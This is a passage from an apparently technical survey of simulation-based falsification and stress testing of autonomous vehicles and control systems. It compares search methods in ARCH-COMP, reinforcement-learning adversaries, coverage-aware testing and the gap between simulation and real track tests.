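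This division loses little here. An image affects the aircraft only through one steering command, and the disturbance model depends only on $\delta$. For any steering error, the most likely image change is therefore the one with the smallest $\delta$ that can produce it. This argument would not hold for a network with several outputs or a memory, because a change with little effect on the current command could matter more later.

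With two possible disturbances per step, tree search found a failure at $\delta = 0.028$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but none at 0.027. Pushing the steering the same way at every step was enough to cause a failure at 0.04 but not at 0.035. At 0.035, the search found that steering the aircraft right and then sharply left took it off the taxiway. When the researchers replaced Marabou with the best of 5,000 random image changes, which took about as long to compute, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centre line.

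The random images also cast doubt on whether the failures found are likely. In the disturbance model, the probability of an image change depends only on its largest pixel difference, so Marabou's carefully chosen pattern counts as no rarer than ordinary noise of the same size, even though real camera noise would hardly ever produce it.

The tree search didn't always find the most likely failure, even under this model. At a maximum $\delta$ of 0.035, it found a failure with a log-likelihood of −148 when it had two disturbances to choose from. With six, including the original two, it returned a failure with a log-likelihood of −250, although the more likely sequence was still available.

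The search did expose a weakness that engineers can understand. The aircraft left the taxiway when it crossed the centre line in a gap between the painted dashes. When the researchers repeated the same disturbances from other starting points, the aircraft left the taxiway only if it again crossed the line in a gap.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) tests a taxiing network from Boeing by searching over six numbers that describe the scene, including the aircraft's initial position and orientation, rather than over pixels. The flight simulator can produce all the resulting images, but the search can't find a failure caused by a skid mark or a puddle unless one of the six numbers describes it.

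## Which approach finds failures with the fewest simulations

Several methods often suit the same simulator, and the choice then depends largely on how many runs each needs. In most papers, the people who developed the new method also set up the methods it is compared with. ARCH-COMP's falsification category is closer to a neutral comparison, because each team runs its own tool on a shared set of models.

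Many of the tools share older software. ARIsTEO and ATheNA both build on S-TaLiRo, a Matlab toolbox that searches for runs with low robustness. S-TaLiRo's Python version, Ψ-TaLiRo, entered with a form of Bayesian optimisation. ForeSee builds on Breach and succeeds an earlier entrant, a tree-search version of FalStar. The AST Toolbox, a package for adaptive stress testing, did not take part in 2025 or 2026, so the results don't show how it compares.

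### How the competition works

The 2026 edition had 30 requirements on eight models. Ten concern a car's automatic gearbox, and six concern the chain of five cars. The rest cover an engine's fuel control, a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance, the steam condenser, a pacemaker, and a set of synthetic models.

Teams can enter in two input formats, one that lets them choose how to describe the inputs and one that fixes the description. In the fixed format for the chain of cars, for example, the first car's throttle and brake can change only every five seconds. Each tool makes ten attempts at each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organisers report how many attempts succeeded, and the mean and median number of simulations those attempts used.

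Teams must also submit the inputs that caused each failure. A separate program checks that these inputs are within the allowed range and violate the requirement. Teams report how many simulations they used to find the inputs, but the program doesn't check that number.

Two of the 2026 entrants work differently from the tools in earlier sections. One, *GLLMPro*, uses the large language model GPT-5 to propose inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and limits of the inputs, and the robustness of past runs. The model returns up to eight proposals at a time, and the tool discards any that are invalid or repeat an earlier test.

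*FalCAuN* restricts each input to a few values, such as a throttle of 0, 50 or 100, and learns a finite-state machine that approximates the simulator. A verification program then searches this machine for a violation, which FalCAuN tests on the simulator. FalCAuN can reuse the machine for other requirements on the same model, but it has results only for the free format.

### Results by requirement

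The table shows some of the results that Khandait and colleagues reported in 2026 for the fixed format. Each cell shows the number of successful attempts out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. A dash means there is no result, possibly because the tool doesn't support the model or the team didn't run the test.

| Requirement | Random inputs | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | FlexiFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
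|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox, speed below 120 (AT1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | – | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Gearbox, third gear (AT53) | 10 (1.5) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (13) | 10 (13) | 10 (75) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (4) |
| Gearbox, speed at low revs (AT6b) | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (265) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| Magnet, stricter version (NNβ) | – | 4 (358) | 1 (305) | – | – | 5 (809) | 10 (170) | 0 |
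| Chain of cars (CC2) | 10 (12) | 10 (11) | 10 (84) | 10 (4) | – | 0 | 10 (1) | 10 (15) |
| Chain of cars (CC4) | 0 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (44) | – | 8 (523) | – | 1 (1,387) |
| Chain of cars (CC5) | 10 (37) | 10 (33) | 10 (92) | 10 (5) | 10 (450) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |
| Pacemaker | 6 (576) | 7 (784) | 10 (130) | – | – | 0 | 10 (5) | 10 (201) |
| Steam condenser | – | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | – | 0 |

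CRLFal, the reinforcement-learning tool, has the strongest record on the models it was tested on. It found a failure in every run for all ten gearbox requirements and for five of the six chain-of-cars requirements, averaging at most 54 simulations on each. It has no results for the magnet, the fuel control, the condenser or the pacemaker.

ForeSee did well on the difficult CC4 but never falsified CC2, which random inputs falsified in about 12 simulations. It also failed on the pacemaker, which GLLMPro usually falsified within a few tries. The tools therefore rank quite differently on CC4 than on the pacemaker.

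AT1 is hard for some search methods and trivial for others. The solution is full throttle throughout with no braking, so a tester who starts with extreme inputs would find it on the first try. Random inputs almost never come close to it. ATheNA's hand-written score for this rule guides the search towards it, but simulated annealing still didn't find it in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each.

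GLLMPro needed one simulation for AT1. The team kept the original names of the inputs, so the language model could use its general knowledge of what a throttle does. The gearbox model has also been a public benchmark since 2015, so the language model's training data may include solutions. With a company's unpublished software, the language model could benefit from the input names but not from published solutions.

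### How much better than random inputs

Random inputs falsified 15 of the fixed-format requirements in all ten attempts. The next table shows how many of those 15 each tool also falsified in every attempt, using fewer simulations on average than random inputs.

| Tool | Requirements with a result | Always successful, with fewer simulations than random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CRLFal | 13 | 10 |
| ARIsTEO | 15 | 9 |
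| ForeSee | 15 | 9 |
| GLLMPro | 15 | 8 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 15 | 8 |
| ATheNA | 15 | 5 |
| FlexiFal | 13 | 2 |

Many of these differences, such as ARIsTEO's 33 simulations on CC5 against 37 for random search, are small enough to be chance. The number of random tries before a success has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so the average of ten attempts has a standard error of around 30%.

The gains over random inputs are clearest on requirements where random inputs need hundreds of simulations to find a failure. On AT6b, CRLFal needed about a ninth as many simulations as random inputs, and ForeSee needed about half as many. FlexiFal's initial training runs are wasteful when a few random inputs would have been enough, but on AT6b they reduced the total number of simulations.

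Random inputs never falsified four of the requirements, and on three of these at least one tool succeeded in every attempt. However, one of these four results looks wrong. The rule AFC27 applies when the throttle jumps from below 8.8 to above 40, or the reverse. In the fixed format, about half of all random inputs should contain such a jump during the relevant period. ARIsTEO falsified this rule in six simulations on average and GLLMPro in one or two, yet random inputs never did in up to 15,000. The random baseline may have used a different set-up for this model.

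### What the numbers leave out

Because the averages cover only successful attempts, a tool that often fails can look fast if its few successes come early. On CCx, which combines rules about all four gaps in the chain of cars, ATheNA succeeded three times, averaging 47 simulations, while random inputs succeeded six times, averaging 397. If each failed attempt used its full 1,500 simulations, ATheNA used about 3,550 simulations per success and random inputs about 1,400.

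The same calculation accounts for different budgets. CRLFal ran at most 100 simulations per attempt and ForeSee at most 1,500, and both falsified CC4 in eight attempts out of ten. CRLFal used about 70 simulations per success and ForeSee about 900, so CRLFal's advantage here doesn't come from its smaller budget.

Ψ-TaLiRo's figures are harder to compare with those of other tools. It shares one budget of 1,500 simulations across all of a model's requirements, while other tools get 1,500 for each. It also succeeded only once on CC4, but its mean is given as 1,387 simulations and its median as 1,500, which can't both describe one attempt. The figures would make sense if they included failed attempts, each counted at the full budget, which would make the tool look slower than the others.

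Work done before the counted search is harder to correct for. The counts leave out the reverse-engineering behind ATheNA's scores. FlexiFal's team used trial and error to find the smallest training set that still led to a counterexample, so the tool's perfect record in 2026 partly reflects that tuning. In the 2019 competition, a reinforcement-learning tool needed only one simulation on some problems, but that count excluded all its training simulations.

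The check of submitted counterexamples also has gaps. In 2026 it didn't cover the F-16 or the synthetic models. It rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs for the fuel-control model because the file format had rounded a throttle angle from just under the limit up to the limit. It also couldn't confirm all of FalCAuN's results, because FalCAuN ignores some of what a signal does between samples.

#### Changes since 2025

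FReaK, the competition's most efficient recent entrant, didn't take part in 2026. It fits an approximate linear model to past runs, calculates which inputs should give the lowest robustness, tries them on the simulator and refits the model. In the free format in 2025, it succeeded in every attempt on every requirement for which it had a result, usually with fewer than ten simulations. It was the only tool to falsify the steam condenser, needing 45 simulations on average.

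FReaK's results depended on the input format. On CC4, it needed 177 simulations with the inputs its team chose and 1,350 with the fixed ones. These counts exclude the time FReaK spends fitting models and solving optimisation problems. That time matters little when a simulation takes an hour, but it can exceed the time saved by running fewer simulations when each one takes a fraction of a second.

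ARIsTEO's results on the gearbox rule AT6c changed so much between 2025 and 2026 that they cast doubt on finer comparisons. In the free format, it falsified the rule in all ten attempts in 2025 and in none in 2026. Both reports describe the same configuration, and chance can't explain so large a change. Either the set-up changed in a way the reports don't mention, or the result depends on a detail that nobody has identified.

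*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also introduced the five synthetic models, because the field has too few benchmarks. The program FalBenchGen generates them by training recurrent neural networks on inputs and outputs that fit a chosen STL formula. New models make it harder for a tool to do well only because its developers have spent years working on the same gearbox model. Tools already rank differently on the synthetic models. In 2026, ForeSee falsified SB5 in four of ten attempts, while CRLFal falsified it in all ten, with an average of nine simulations. No tool falsified SB2 in 2025 or 2026.

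The organisers declared no winner in 2025 or 2026, which is fair because the missing entries alone would make an overall ranking arbitrary. All these models are also simulated with only a few input signals, and none includes the cameras, traffic and pedestrians that a driving system must handle.

### A driving comparison that a setting reversed

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) presented MORLOT, which uses reinforcement learning to make a simulated car break any of six requirements. In the paper's experiments, MORLOT found more kinds of violation than random testing did. One of the more careful comparisons for driving systems began as an attempt to reproduce this result.

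In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code. They tested TransFuser, a neural network that drives from camera and lidar data, in the CARLA simulator. TransFuser had to drive a straight road, a left turn and a right turn, each with one vehicle in front and one pedestrian. At each step the search could slightly change the other vehicle's steering or throttle, the pedestrian's movement, or the weather and light. Each method had four hours per attempt and made 20 attempts on each route.

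A setting in the code, at first undocumented, controlled how it detected collisions. By default, random testing counted a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero, but in most collisions the distance came close to zero without reaching it. MORLOT also used the simulator's collision sensors, so it recorded the kind of crash that random testing caused but missed. The table shows the average number of violations per attempt.

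| Route | MORLOT | Random, with collision sensors | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.2 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Left turn | 16.4 | 15.4 | 5.5 |
| Right turn | 5.5 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

The difference between the two methods disappeared once both used the sensors. Giamattei and colleagues also found that MORLOT had learned so little because it stored what it learned in a table with one row per state, and each state was a set of 19 numbers, most of them continuous. The same state almost never occurred twice, so the table kept growing and MORLOT rarely used an old entry. MORLOT also spent much of its time trying to make the car hit fixed objects such as signs, which gave high rewards for near misses but never led to a violation.

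They then replaced the table with a deep Q-network, which can generalise between similar states, and gave it the single goal of causing a collision with the vehicle in front. On the straight road and the right turn, the network caused about twice as many collisions on average as random testing, but on the left turn it did worse than random testing. The four hours included all of the network's training.

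With the same algorithm and reward, the adversary beat random testing on the straight road and the right turn but did worse than it on the left turn. The difference comes from the reward, which rises as the two vehicles get closer and jumps when they collide. On the first two roads, the adversary learned to steer its vehicle into roadside obstacles, which left the back of the vehicle sticking out into the lane, where TransFuser hit it. On the left turn, steering to get closer rarely led to a collision. Random actions mostly cancelled out there, so the vehicle went straight into an obstacle at the start of the bend and blocked the road.

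### Spreading tests out

Random testing is also a strong baseline when the system under test is a trained agent. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested four agents that each failed only 56 to 226 times in 100,000 random tests. One balances a pole on a cart, one lands a spacecraft, one drives an underpowered car up a hill, and one controls a humanoid robot. Each test sets only the starting conditions, which range from two numbers for the spacecraft and the car to 47 for the humanoid.

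*Priority random testing* does not use the results of earlier runs. It picks a value in the largest gap between those already tried for one input, then does the same for each of the other inputs, considering only nearby tests. It tends to try the limits of each range first. The tester can redirect it to where the task seems hardest, which for the hill-climbing car is starting at rest at the bottom of the valley.

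The comparison included four other methods. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz mutate earlier tests, partly guided by the agent's reward, and QD evolves a varied set of tests. G-Model trains a diffusion model to generate tests. The table gives the average number of tests to the first failure over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Pole | Spacecraft | Hill-climbing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority random testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
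| Plain random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Random testing beat all four methods on the pole and the spacecraft. Every successful run with the pole earns the same reward, so the methods that follow the reward have nothing to guide them. With the spacecraft, many safe starts earn low rewards and draw the search away from the failures. The reward helps with the hill-climbing car, where low-reward starts surround the failures, and MDPFuzz found a failure after 96 tests.

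But MDPFuzz's count excludes the 2,000 passing tests it received beforehand. With those included, it used about as many tests on the car as random testing. It was also slow on the humanoid, where one part of it needed about 553 seconds to analyse each test. Preparing the 2,000 tests would have taken more than 12 days, so Lin and colleagues had to switch that part off.

Priority random testing did much better than plain random testing on all four tasks, but the testers had told it where failures were likely, which for three of the tasks was at the limits of the inputs. No method in the comparison simply drew random tests near those limits, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from this hint and how much from spreading the tests out. The hill-climbing car results are some evidence that spreading helped, because the method needed only a fifth as many tests as random testing even though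 the hint was slightly wrong. On the humanoid, the advantage of priority random testing over CureFuzz and QD was not statistically significant.

The comparison also put the four rival methods at a disadvantage. Their developers mostly judged them by the total number of failures found, and a method that searches thoroughly around its first failure may do well by that measure even if it takes a long time to find that failure.

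### Why no search is best on every problem

No experiment can establish a universal ranking of these algorithms, because all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, as long as they never try the same input twice. Wolpert and Macready proved this result, called the *no-free-lunch theorem*, in 1997.

The drift example with five possible values per gust shows why. One in 380 of its sequences fails, but the search that sets one gust at a time needs at most 40 runs, because a stronger gust always moves the vehicle further. Now suppose we shuffle the final positions at random among the sequences. Earlier runs then give no information about which untried sequences fail, so any method needs about 380 runs on average to find a failure.

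The set of all possible problems includes every such shuffle, and nearly all of them are as disordered as this one. A search that beats random inputs on orderly problems must therefore do worse than random inputs on others. Real simulators are orderly in that similar inputs usually lead to similar runs, so testers can still expect some methods to beat random inputs. But simulators differ in the kind of order they have. For example, the extreme inputs that immediately falsify a gearbox rule don't help find a failure that needs a precisely timed, moderate disturbance.

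A ranking of methods on one class of systems is therefore weak evidence about their ranking on another. A company that tests successive versions of the same software can get a more relevant ranking by running several methods on an old version whose failures it already knows. The comparison would use random inputs as the baseline and count every simulation, including those used for training and tuning.

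## Whether the failures found are plausible, varied and real

Counting simulations treats every failure as equally useful. But of a thousand failures found, most may involve a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, the rest may be near copies of one another, or the real vehicle may have none of them.

### Adversaries that behave absurdly

In falsification, any disturbance sequence that breaks the requirement counts as a failure, and making a pedestrian run at the car is often the easiest way to break it. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), the failing scenarios that testing algorithms generate may never occur in the real world.

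Adaptive stress testing responds to this by rewarding likely disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) recommends looking for the most likely failures "as predicted by a probabilistic model of the environment", and the result can only be as good as that model. In the drift example, the most likely failure stayed the same when the gusts were 10% stronger than the engineers assumed. It is much more sensitive to the shape of the distribution. Suppose the gusts still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but extreme gusts are more common than under a normal distribution. With one standard choice, a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the density of a gust $x$ is proportional to $1/(1+x^2)^2$. The two counterexamples from the first section then compare as follows:

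$$\frac{p(\text{one gust of 16, then calm})}{p(\text{sixteen gusts of 1})} = \frac{(1+1^2)^{2 \times 16}}{(1+16^2)^2} = \frac{2^{32}}{257^2} \approx 65{,}000.$$

The single gust's probability density was about $10^{52}$ times lower than the steady side wind's under the normal distribution, but is now 65,000 times higher. An engineer who wrongly assumed a normal distribution would prepare the vehicle for a steady side wind when a single violent gust is more likely.

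Testers can fit the disturbance model to data, as O'Kelly and colleagues did with recordings of highway traffic and the ACAS X team did with radar tracks. But recordings mostly show ordinary behaviour, so the model has to extrapolate to the rare manoeuvres that cause failures. Lee and colleagues thought that even the radar-based model made sudden climbs and dives too common.

Without a trustworthy disturbance model, the tester can set the adversary's aggression directly. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, train an adversary car with the reward

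$$r = \sin(\alpha)\, r_{\text{adv}} + \cos(\alpha)\, r_{\text{eff}} + \omega_p\, r_{\text{penalty}} + \omega_c\, r_{\text{collision}},$$

where $r_{\text{adv}}$ rewards interference with the car under test and $r_{\text{eff}}$ rewards efficient driving. The other terms account for breaches of driving norms, such as leaving the lane, and for collisions. The tester sets $\alpha$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. At 0 the adversary gains nothing from interfering, at $\pi/4$ interference and efficiency have equal weight, and at $\pi/2$ efficiency no longer counts. The network receives $\alpha$ as an input, so one trained policy covers every level. It can only slow down, keep its speed or speed up, which rules out swerving into the other car.

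A tester could raise $\alpha$ gradually and record the value at which the car under test begins to fail. But $\alpha$ is not a probability, so a failure at $\alpha = \pi/4$ doesn't show how often real drivers behave that way.

#### Collisions that are the car's own fault

Engineers may learn little from even a likely collision if the car could not have avoided it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) therefore changed the reward to favour collisions in which the car behaved improperly under *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). RSS is a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone obeyed them.

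One RSS rule sets the minimum gap between a car and whatever is ahead of it. With no reaction time, as in this study, the gap is

$$d = \frac{v_1^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2\,b_{\max}},$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_1$ is the car's speed, $v_2$ is the speed of whatever is ahead in the same direction, $b_{\min}$ is the braking that the rules demand of the car, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest possible braking ahead. With the study's value of 0.7 times gravity for $b_{\min}$, a car at 11 m/s needs about 9 metres to a pedestrian in its lane. A similar rule covers sideways gaps. When both gaps are too small, the car has to respond as the rules prescribe, for example by braking at least as hard as $b_{\min}$.

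The new reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke these rules for more than a set share of the run. Runs without such a failure receive a penalty. In the printed formula, this penalty grows with the share of the run in which the car broke the rules, although it should shrink to serve the method's aim.

Corso and colleagues trained two adversaries, one with each reward, on a crossing with a single pedestrian, then sampled 1,000 runs from each adversary. With the ordinary reward, the car was not to blame in most collisions. In one, it slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the RSS reward, the car broke the rules at some point in every collision, and in most collisions it did so for over a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise led the car to drive on when the pedestrian stepped out in front of it.

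That second collision is more useful for an engineer to investigate, but it depends on the noise model. The search drew every sensor error from between 0 and 1, so all the errors were positive, whereas an ordinary sensor's errors can be positive or negative. The chosen reaction time and braking limits also affect which collisions count as the car's fault. Tuncali and Fainekos avoided rules about blame by giving the best scores to near misses and gentle collisions.

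Path planning is the family most open to the criticism that the failures it finds are implausible. A basic rapidly-exploring random tree does not favour likely disturbances, and a backward search may start from a situation that the car would never get into. Optimisers and trained adversaries also do not favour likely disturbances when their score leaves out likelihood. Importance sampling always uses a disturbance model, so it gives an absurd failure little weight, provided the model makes that failure improbable.

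### The same failure again and again

In a second experiment, Corso and colleagues used two cars and two pedestrians. With the ordinary reward, tree search returned 25 failures of the same kind, in which the first car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian came too close to it. They then added a bonus for each new failure, equal to a constant $\gamma$ times its average distance from the best failures already found. To measure the distance between two runs, the algorithm divides each path into the same number of segments and averages the distances between the centres of matching segments.

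| Kind of failure | Ordinary reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the same number of iterations, 10 of the 25 failures now pointed to possible faults in how the cars drove. The other 15 were still the unhelpful kind. The study tested the bonus and the RSS reward separately, so it doesn't show whether using both together would have removed the unhelpful failures.

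The bonus can also make the failures less plausible. Suppose the drift vehicle fails on both sides, and the search has already found the steady wind of 1 that pushes it to the right. A steady wind of strength $a$ from the other side produces a path that is on average $8.5(1+a)$ away from the first one. Its log-likelihood is $-8a^2$ plus a constant, which makes its total reward

$$8.5\,\gamma\,(1+a) - 8a^2.$$

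For $\gamma$ up to about 1.9, the best steady wind that causes a failure on the left has a strength of 1, as the tester would want. At $\gamma = 4$ it has a strength of 2.1, and its probability density is more than a trillion times lower. The stronger wind now scores higher because it carries the vehicle further from the earlier path, even though a weaker wind would also cause the failure.

Avoiding repeats matters most when tests are scarce. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) compared ways of choosing 50 trials from a set of 824, with failures weighted by their impact. The best adaptive strategy achieved 86% of what a perfect choice would have found, while even allocation achieved 25%. With 700 trials, the adaptive strategies reached almost 100%, while random and even allocation reached 81% to 82% because they kept testing scenarios that could add nothing more.

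#### Choosing tests by coverage

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, look for varied failures of an expensive *target*, such as a real robot, with help from a cheap *proxy*, such as a simulator. After a few random tests, the method repeats four steps:

1. Group the scenarios tested so far into clusters, and shortlist untried scenarios that lie far from every cluster or between clusters.
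2. Predict how badly the target would do in each shortlisted scenario, using a neural network trained on the target's results and a correction based on the proxy's.
3. Keep the scenarios whose predicted severity exceeds a threshold, divide them into as many clusters as the next batch has tests, and run the scenario nearest the centre of each.
4. Retrain the network on the new results.

One of their experiments shows what the parts contribute. The target task was perceiving vehicles in real road images from the KITTI dataset, and the proxy was the same task on a synthetic copy of the scenes. Coverage is the average distance between failing scenarios.

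| Version of the method | Tests that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 24% | 0.78 |
| Without the proxy (two variants) | 14% and 17% | 0.79 and 0.72 |
| Without the shortlist or the final clustering | 32% | 0.48 |
| Shortlist only | 11% | 0.91 |

The method found a third more failures without the two steps that promote variety, but these failures were much closer together. A benchmark that counts failures would rank this version first, although many of its failures may have the same cause.

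Coverage is an imperfect measure of variety because it compares scenarios rather than faults. Two streets that look quite different can trigger the same mistake in the perception software. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs scenarios to be described in a way that makes the distance between them meaningful. The temporal-logic failure descriptions from the section on optimisation come closer to grouping failures by cause.

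A 2025 paper by some of the same researchers, *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning*, addresses the related problem of finding failures directly on the target with a limited budget. Parashar and colleagues list it among methods whose surrogates can perform poorly when scenarios have many inputs or failures form a complicated pattern. This is one reason they chose a neural network and measured novelty separately from the surrogate.

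Reinforcement learning finds the most repetitive failures, because training pushes a policy towards one best answer. In the truck study, for example, the adversary's collisions all followed a similar pattern. A cross-entropy search with a single normal distribution has the same weakness. Tree searches are designed to spread out, and multilevel splitting can preserve several kinds of failure if its first population contains runs that lead to each of them.

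### Failures that belong to the simulator

Plausible, varied failures are still of little use if the real machine doesn't share them. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish *false alarms*, simulated failures that don't happen in reality, from *false confidence*, which arises when a simulator misses real failures. Most of the 235 studies they reviewed on the gap between simulation and reality tried to reduce it, but only 61 measured it in more than one respect, such as sensor data and safety outcomes. Even those measurements don't establish which differences change a test's result.

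#### Replaying failures on a test track

The most direct check is to repeat simulated failures with the real machine. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this with a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. In a detailed simulation of a Californian test site, they varied when the pedestrian set off, how far it walked before stopping, and how long it hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of 1,294 simulations. They then ran seven of the tests at the real site, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

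| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five unsafe runs in the first row was a collision. The simulation was clearly informative, since 63% of the runs it predicted to be unsafe were unsafe on the track, compared with 7% of the rest. But the 63% comes from only two tests, both from the same cluster of failures. Another group of simulated failures was too hard to reproduce with the track equipment.

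The real results also varied widely. Four runs of one test had minimum distances between 2.1 and 6.2 metres. The unsafe run in the second row came within 1.9 metres, although the simulation had predicted 5.9. Part of the variation arose because somebody at the track had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Setting up the equipment took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so a tester can replay only a small selection of what a search finds.

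Failures that only just break the requirement are the least likely to recur on the real system. Suppose a simulator of the drift example exaggerates the effect of every gust by 10%. The most likely failure in this simulator is a steady wind of 0.91, which takes the simulated vehicle to 16 but the real one only to 14.5. A steady wind of 1.2 makes both vehicles fail. A search for the most likely failure returns a run at the threshold, where a small error in the simulator can change the result. Testers who plan to replay failures should include some that break the requirement by a wider margin.

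#### When simulation is wrong in both directions

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares tests run in simulation with the same tests run on a small physical car on indoor tracks. One of the two driving systems tested was a single neural network that steered from camera images, and the other had separate parts for detecting obstacles with a depth sensor, planning a path and following it. The study also tried two mixtures of simulation and reality. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, the real car drives but receives simulated sensor data. In *mixed reality*, it receives real sensor data with virtual objects added.

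The table gives the number of failed runs in the three tests where the results differed.

| Test | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles near a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

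The first row is a false alarm. The network had learned from real images, and in this test it failed every time it received simulated ones. The other two rows are cases of false confidence. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs in simulation and in reality, so its failures in reality came from perception. The simulated car also travelled 30% too far for the same throttle, but this affected the results less.

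Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) similarly consider some simulators adequate for testing planning and control but unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor effects are hard to reproduce.

Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in all three tests, but it needs a physical car and runs in real time. A tester can use it to check a short list of failures, but it is too slow for a search that needs thousands of runs.

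### Searching across several simulators

Checking failures in a second simulator is cheaper than checking them on a test track. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco tested three lane-keeping systems by searching for roads on which the systems would leave their lane. When the search used one simulator, 47% of the failures it found also occurred in other simulators. When they ran the search separately in two simulators and combined the results, the share was 65%.

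Their own method, MultiSim, reached 70% by running every road in two simulators during the search. It is a genetic algorithm that treats the score in each simulator as a separate objective and also favours roads whose scores are close, so roads that fail in only one simulator produce fewer descendants. In one version, a classifier predicts which roads the simulators will disagree on, so the search can skip them.

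Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence of a real failure than a track test. The study treats a failure in all three simulators as a true defect, but simulators can share a flaw. A network trained on real images may perform badly on computer-generated ones, as the small car's did near the bend, so it could fail in all three simulators and still drive well in reality.

#### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

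A tester can search for failures in a fast simulator and then adapt them to a much slower, more detailed one. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) does this with the *backward algorithm*. The algorithm starts the detailed simulator ten steps before the end of a failing run from the fast simulator and trains an adversary to cause a failure from there. After each success it moves the starting point four steps earlier, until the adversary can cause a failure from the beginning of the run.

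The adversary can depart from the original run, so the method can still find a failure when that run's exact disturbances no longer cause one. If five consecutive moves produce no failure, the algorithm rejects the original run as an artefact of the fast simulator. Rejecting a run often takes little computing, because the first attempts cover only the last few steps.

The method was tested on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with different simplifications in the fast simulator. The adversary began with the policy already trained in the fast simulator. The table gives the number of simulated steps before the first failure in the detailed simulator.

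| Simplification in the fast simulator | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Fast steps used beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| Car's tracking filter switched off | 44,800 | 2,750 | 112,000 |

The backward algorithm needed 6% to 34% as many detailed steps as the direct search, not counting its fast steps. In the last row, the method saves computing only if a fast step takes less than about 38% of the computing of a detailed one. If it takes 1%, the total falls to about 9% of that for the direct search. The method also has to start the detailed simulator partway through a run. Because it begins with failures from the fast simulator, it may miss a kind of failure that only the detailed simulator can produce.

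#### Correcting a proxy with a few real tests

Parashar and colleagues don't require a proxy failure to recur exactly. They estimate how well the proxy predicts the target's behaviour in similar scenarios and give its results a matching weight. The prediction for a scenario averages over $n$ nearby scenarios with both a predicted target result $\hat{y}_i$ and a proxy result $y_i$, and over $k$ more that have only proxy results:

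$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat{y}_i - \beta y_i\big) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+k} y_j.$$

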